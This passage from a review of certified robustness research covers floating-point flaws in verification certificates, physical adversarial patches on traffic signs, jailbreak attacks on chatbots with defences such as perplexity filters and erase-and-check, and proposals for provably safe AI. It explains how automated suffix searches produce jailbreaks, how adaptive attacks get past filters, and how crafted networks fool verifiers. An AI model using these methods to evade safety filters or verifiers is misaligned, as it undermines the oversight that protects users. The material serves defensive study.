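The proofs behind these certificates assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. In *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, Voráček and Hein (2022) showed that this rounding can make a smoothing certificate false. They built a classifier for a single pixel. When a computer adds noise to a pixel of brightness 210/255, rounding limits the result to certain numbers, and the classifier outputs "yes" if its input looks like one of them.

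All 100,000 noisy copies of that pixel got a "yes", so the smoothing formula gave a certified radius of 1.26. A black pixel is only about 0.8 away, within that radius, but 46% of its noisy copies got a "yes", so the majority vote changed to "no". The proof assumes that the noisy copies of two nearby images overlap heavily, but after rounding, the classifier could distinguish many of them.

The same trick works on whole images. Voráček and Hein built a classifier that sorts CIFAR-10 images into two groups. It has certificates of radius 3 for 1,000 test images, even though each of those images has an adversarial example within a distance of 1. They suggest that a dishonest company could use such a model to pass a safety test. They found no substantial problem in the ordinary classifiers they tested, and their corrected procedure adds almost no computation for images.

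Rounding also affects interval methods such as IBP. A verifier can round its bounds outwards so that they contain the exact mathematical result, but the network in use may not produce that result. Computers can get different answers when they add the same numbers in a different order, and the order can depend on the hardware and software. In standard double precision, (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 1 gives 1, while 10²⁰ + (−10²⁰ + 1) gives 0, because rounding loses the 1.

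Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect features of the system they run on and change their behaviour in response. These networks misled every verifier the team tested. The team argues that a proof covering the deployed network would need much more computation.

One alternative is to verify the program that runs the network instead of an idealised version of it. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) shows that the 32-bit implementation of SoftSign, a function that some networks use in place of ReLU, sometimes decreases as its input grows, although the mathematical function never does. IBP's rule for functions like SoftSign is valid only if they never decrease.

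The false certificates from both teams required a network designed to produce them. They are therefore more of a concern when a model's supplier might cheat than when the supplier is honest and an outsider alters the images sent to the model.

### Traffic signs and printed patches

*Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) tested PatchCleanser on 2,000 photographs of German road signs, with patches covering 2.4% of the image. The two normally trained classifiers recognised 97.9% and 99.2% of the unattacked signs, but PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% and 4.8%.

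A traffic sign's meaning often depends on a small symbol in the middle. For the smaller network, a mask near the edge of the image caused about 3% errors, while each of the four central masks caused 50% to 59%. Speed limits of 30, 50 and 80 look the same when the digits are hidden, and none of the 651 speed-limit signs received a certificate from that network.

Saxena and colleagues then trained the classifiers on signs covered by pairs of the defence's masks, with extra weight on the centre. Certified accuracy rose to 53.5% and 60.0%, while clean accuracy with the defence fell by 0.6 and 2.4 percentage points. Under an actual patch attack, the defended classifiers were 80.9% and 85.7% accurate, although the attack targeted the classifier without its defence. With normal training, accuracy under attack had been slightly lower with the defence than without it.

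The traffic-sign study used only digital patches. A real patch must also work after being printed and captured by a camera, and under changes in angle, distance and light, as *AdvScene* (2026) notes. Attackers prepare for these conditions by optimising the patch over many simulated rotations, sizes and brightness levels. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that its patches still had high success rates after being printed and placed in real scenes.

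A patch certificate holds for any pattern, so a better printed pattern cannot break it. But the certificate covers only patches up to a set size in pixels, and a sticker can exceed that limit because it takes up more pixels as the camera approaches. Each certificate also applies to only one photograph, so each new frame needs its own.

Evidence from printed patches is still uneven. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) says that many studies test only digitally, and that physical tests often present isolated successes without a measure that allows fair comparison. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* includes one of the more systematic tests, which used 540 frames from a phone camera to evaluate empirical defences against printed patches. The defences did worst when the camera was within about 30 degrees of facing the patch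 head-on, where average precision was 30% to 50% lower than at other angles. Brighter light weakened the attack.

Two defences, Local Gradient Smoothing and NAPGuard, largely eliminated the printed patch. A third, PAD, had done well in digital tests but did worse than several others against the printed patch because it often mistook people for patches. Chiang's team had broken Local Gradient Smoothing with digital patches designed to defeat it, so it might still fail against a printed patch designed the same way.

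## How Chiang and AI safety researchers judge verification

In the 2023 dissertation, Chiang wrote that certificates show a model's resilience within a predefined threat model but "don't guarantee real-world infallibility". The rest of the dissertation looks at other ways to make models reliable, including under domain shift, where the data a model receives in use differ from its training data. Pyramid adversarial training, which uses deliberately altered images, helps with domain shift but takes a lot of computation. Chiang developed a variant with comparable benefits that is 30–70% more efficient.

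Chiang then asks in the dissertation why neural networks are fragile. Chiang found that a network's ability to handle new examples comes almost entirely from its architecture, the way its layers fit together. Researchers had commonly credited the training algorithm. Chiang suspected that this architectural bias also helps explain the fragility, and planned to study whether refining it would make networks more reliable.

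ML Anthology, an index of machine learning papers, lists eight by Chiang from 2020 to 2024. All are technical, and none has a title about catastrophic risk, governance or alignment (making AI systems pursue what people want). A 2023 paper on language models, which Chiang wrote with nine co-authors, comes closer to alignment.

### Jailbreaks and a different threat model

Companies train chatbots to refuse harmful requests. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to comply anyway. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues automated the search for jailbreaks. Their program adds a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) to the end of a request and keeps changing the tokens until the model complies. The string usually looks like gibberish.

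*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) tested several empirical defences against this attack, including three that act on the prompt. A perplexity filter rejects text to which a language model assigns a very low probability. Paraphrasing uses another model to rewrite the prompt. Retokenisation randomly splits tokens into smaller pieces. The table shows the results for Vicuna, a small open model. Without an added string, about 5% of the harmful requests succeeded.

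| Defence | Attacks that succeed | Effect on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | None |
| Perplexity filter | 0% | Rejects 11% |
| Paraphrasing | 5% | Answers about 10% worse |
| Retokenisation | 52% | Score on a quality test falls from 54% to 48% |

The team also tried a simple form of adversarial training, which mixed harmful prompts written by people into the training data. It barely helped, and at least 95% of the attacks still succeeded.

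Attackers who knew about the defences did better. When the team made the search favour more natural text, ten-token strings succeeded against the models 52% of the time, and 32% got past a version of the perplexity filter that checks the prompt in short stretches. The team also found a string that made a paraphrasing model repeat a ten-token jailbreak exactly, although this required access to that model's weights. Other researchers soon built attacks that produce natural-looking text and get past perplexity filters.

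Jain and colleagues concluded that the usual threat models for images don't suit language models. Nobody inspects a chatbot's prompts for odd wording, so an attacker has no reason to keep changes small. They proposed limiting the attacker's computation instead, because searching for an attack on a language model takes 100,000 to a million times more computation than attacking an image. They said strict limits on the size of a change are unrealistic even for images, since an attacker can switch to another kind of change, as Ghiasi and colleagues did with shading.

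Chiang's own certificates depend on limits of that kind, so the paper criticises a premise of the earlier work. Proof still has a place in the paper, since one of its open questions is whether researchers can certify the minimum computation an attack needs when parts of the defence are secret.

### Certificates for prompts

Aounon Kumar, who had worked with Chiang on the object detector certificate, took a more direct approach in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023). The paper's defence, erase-and-check, uses a safety filter, a separate model that labels each prompt harmful or safe. Erase-and-check runs the filter on the full prompt, then deletes the last token and runs it again, repeating this until it has deleted a set number of tokens, such as 20. If the filter labels any version harmful, the defence rejects the prompt.

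If an attacker adds up to 20 tokens to the end of a harmful request, one of the shortened versions is the original request. The defence therefore catches every such attack on any request the filter recognises as harmful. PatchCleanser's masks work on the same principle, since one of them must cover everything the attacker added.

The certified detection rate is the filter's detection rate on unaltered harmful requests. It was 92% on 520 requests with the language model Llama 2 as the filter, and 100% on 120 requests with DistilBERT, a much smaller model that the team trained for the task. With a limit of 20 tokens, erase-and-check accepted about 97% of safe prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT.

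The number of checks depends on where the attacker may put the extra tokens. If the attacker may add up to 20 tokens at the end of the prompt, the defence needs 21 checks. If the attacker may scatter tokens anywhere, the defence has to try every combination of deletions, which means about 768,000 versions of a 30-token prompt with up to six scattered tokens. With DistilBERT, the average time per prompt rose from 0.32 seconds for two scattered tokens to 28 seconds for six.

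The certificate covers only added tokens. If an attacker rewords the request, the filter may not label it harmful. The certified rate also doesn't measure false alarms, so a filter that labelled every prompt harmful would score 100%.

SmoothLLM, by Alexander Robey and colleagues, adapts randomized smoothing to text. It randomly changes characters in several copies of a prompt and follows the majority of the model's responses. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives a formula for the chance that this defeats a jailbreak. For example, if each altered copy has an 80% chance of defeating the jailbreak, the chance that at least half of ten copies defeat it is 99.4%.

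SmoothLLM's certificate calculates the chance for each copy by assuming that a jailbreak always fails once a certain number of its characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this assumption rarely holds, because the success rate of real attacks declines gradually as more characters change. The paper replaces the assumption with a failure probability based on tests of two known attacks. This is more realistic, but an attacker could design a jailbreak that survives character changes better than those two. The resulting bound is therefore weaker than Chiang's certificates, which cover every attack within the threat model.

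In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) aim for a guarantee against any attack that replaces up to R tokens of the user's text. Their method makes many copies of the prompt, hides all but a random selection of the user's tokens in each, and takes a vote on whether to refuse. They also fine-tune the model so that it can judge a request from the remaining tokens.

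An attacker can change only the votes of copies that show at least one altered token. Let P₀ be the share of random selections that contain no altered tokens, and p the share of votes for the winning answer before the attack. In the worst case, the attack flips a share 1 − P₀ of all the votes, so the answer is safe if

p − (1 − P₀) > 1/2

The rule in the paper's text and algorithm is weaker. With two possible answers, it requires only that p − (1 − P₀) be greater than zero, which guarantees the winning answer some votes but not a majority. Suppose the user's text has 40 tokens, each copy shows ten of them, and 99% of the copies agree. The paper's rule certifies the answer against 12 replaced tokens, while the correct rule certifies it against two, far fewer than the 20 tokens the automated attacks typically add.

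The error affects the certificates but not the attack experiments. Cheng and colleagues report that their defence cut the success rate of one type of automated attack on the language model Llama 3 from 84.2% to 1.2%, while the model kept 94.1% of its usefulness on harmless prompts.

### The case for provably safe AI

Some AI safety researchers want proofs about much more than the label on an image or a prompt. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that proof is the only path to controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. No system, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood or do something provably impossible.

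Their plan relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find. A checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, needs only about 300 lines of code. People could therefore let an untrusted AI write a program and a proof that the program meets a specification, then check the proof with simple software they trust. Secure hardware would run only programs with valid proofs.

Tegmark and Omohundro, unlike Chiang, mostly do not want to verify neural networks, because they consider the inner workings too messy. They would use networks to discover useful methods, then have AI tools turn those methods into ordinary code. They acknowledge that an AI might have to be an AGI before it could write out all its own knowledge as code, and that by then it could be too late. They propose instead that a second AI study the first one's network and extract the code.

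They cite Gödel's completeness theorem to argue that no other approach will work. The theorem implies that if a safety property has no proof, the axioms allow some situation that violates it, and they expect a powerful AI to find that situation. This reasoning is valid only within the formal description of the system. A violation that the axioms allow may be impossible in reality, and a real attack may use something the axioms leave out.

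The broader proposal in Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, addresses that gap explicitly. Its authors include Tegmark, Omohundro and Christian Szegedy, whose team reported adversarial examples in 2013. Their approach has three parts:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world
- a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects
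- a *verifier*, which proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or limits the probability that it fails

Without a world model, a verifier can only relate a system's inputs to its outputs. Chiang's image certificates prove that a predicted class or bounding box stays nearly the same, but do not cover what a car then does with that information. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10 and specifications from 0 to 7 by how much safety they would provide. An IBP certificate would score 9 as a verifier, but only about 3 for its specification, the level for hand-written properties of limited scope.

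### Whether a formal model can capture the world

Engineers already verify software in safety-critical machines, but their proofs usually cover a small part of what could go wrong. For example, engineers used a formal tool to check the design of the computer that guided NASA's Perseverance rover to its landing on Mars in 2021. The result covered the logic of the design, but not a faulty transistor or the landing itself.

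Some of the proposed applications would need far more detailed models. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an AI that verifies that the risk of harm from a DNA sequence stays below a set limit. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compared the biology this kind of proof requires to "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". In 2022, a leading simulation of a very simple cell covered 20 minutes of its life, whereas a human body has tens of trillions of more complex cells.

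Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong at each step, a plan proved safe for 100 steps has at least a 90% chance of being safe in reality, and one proved safe for 1,000 steps has at least a 37% chance. This is a sensible way to use a proof, but the 0.1% must come from evidence about the world, so the guarantee is only as reliable as that estimate.

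They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, accurate models of the world must be possible. But an attacker needs only enough knowledge to find one harmful plan that works, while a verifier's model must include everything that could make an approved plan harmful. They argue more convincingly that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit, so regulators and other outsiders can challenge them.

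### Robustness and what people want

Even with a perfect world model, developers would still have to decide what to prove. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. Developers could replace "harmful" with a measurable criterion, but a system that optimises hard for that criterion may satisfy it and still cause harm.

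But a specification does not have to describe everything people value. Developers could try to rule out only catastrophic actions, which may be easier to define. They could also train a slow, careful model of a human overseer and prove that a faster system never does anything this model would reject. The proof would then depend on the overseer model being right, and the verifier might have to run that model far more often than training does.

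Certificates for pixels and tokens avoid the problem by proving something much simpler, that a decision stays the same. The decision can still be bad. A chatbot that complied with every request would be perfectly robust in this sense, because no change to a prompt could alter its decision. A system with harmful goals could also act on them in response to ordinary inputs without invalidating its robustness certificates.

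In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) list robustness and alignment as separate problems. They urge robustness researchers to look beyond small changes to inputs and study attacks that people can see or that defenders have not anticipated. They also call for better certificates. Robustness still matters for alignment, because other safety measures may rely on components that an attacker could fool, such as the filter in erase-and-check.

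### What automated proof changes

In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro thought the two hard steps were writing the code and finding the proof. The best AI system they cited could prove 82.6% of the Metamath theorems in a test, and verified operating systems such as seL4 had taken people enormous effort. They predicted that AI would soon take over this work. That prediction has held up well for mathematics, where AI systems now write machine-checked proofs of research-level results.

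Making proofs easier to produce is most useful where the specification is short and the system is software. Examples include proving that nobody can log in to a computer without valid credentials, or that a program translated into a new language behaves like the original. Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to build verified software, but argues that such software is no substitute for work on AI safety, and that developers who relied on it instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive.

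A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses what people meant. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could also help with this by proposing specifications, criticising them and finding cases where two versions conflict. People would still have to decide which version they want. A proof can also leave out part of the machine, and attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

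Better proofs would raise the certified accuracy of Chiang's patch classifiers only slightly. A standard attack already lowers their accuracy almost to the certified figure, and an image can't be certified if an attack on it succeeds. Any large improvement would have to come from a more robust classifier. Better proofs may help the object detector more, because its certificate is looser.

Researchers are still working out how to build world models that a verifier can use. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that AI agents learn to predict their environment while building a simpler symbolic version of it for formal analysis. The agents could then detect and correct departures from their specifications.

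Yu (2026) warns in *Towards Safe World Models*, a review of 163 works, that accurate predictions alone would not make such a model safe. Errors in what a system observes, remembers or expects can lead to unsafe decisions and persist when the system updates itself. A verifier that relied on the same model could then approve those decisions with a valid proof.
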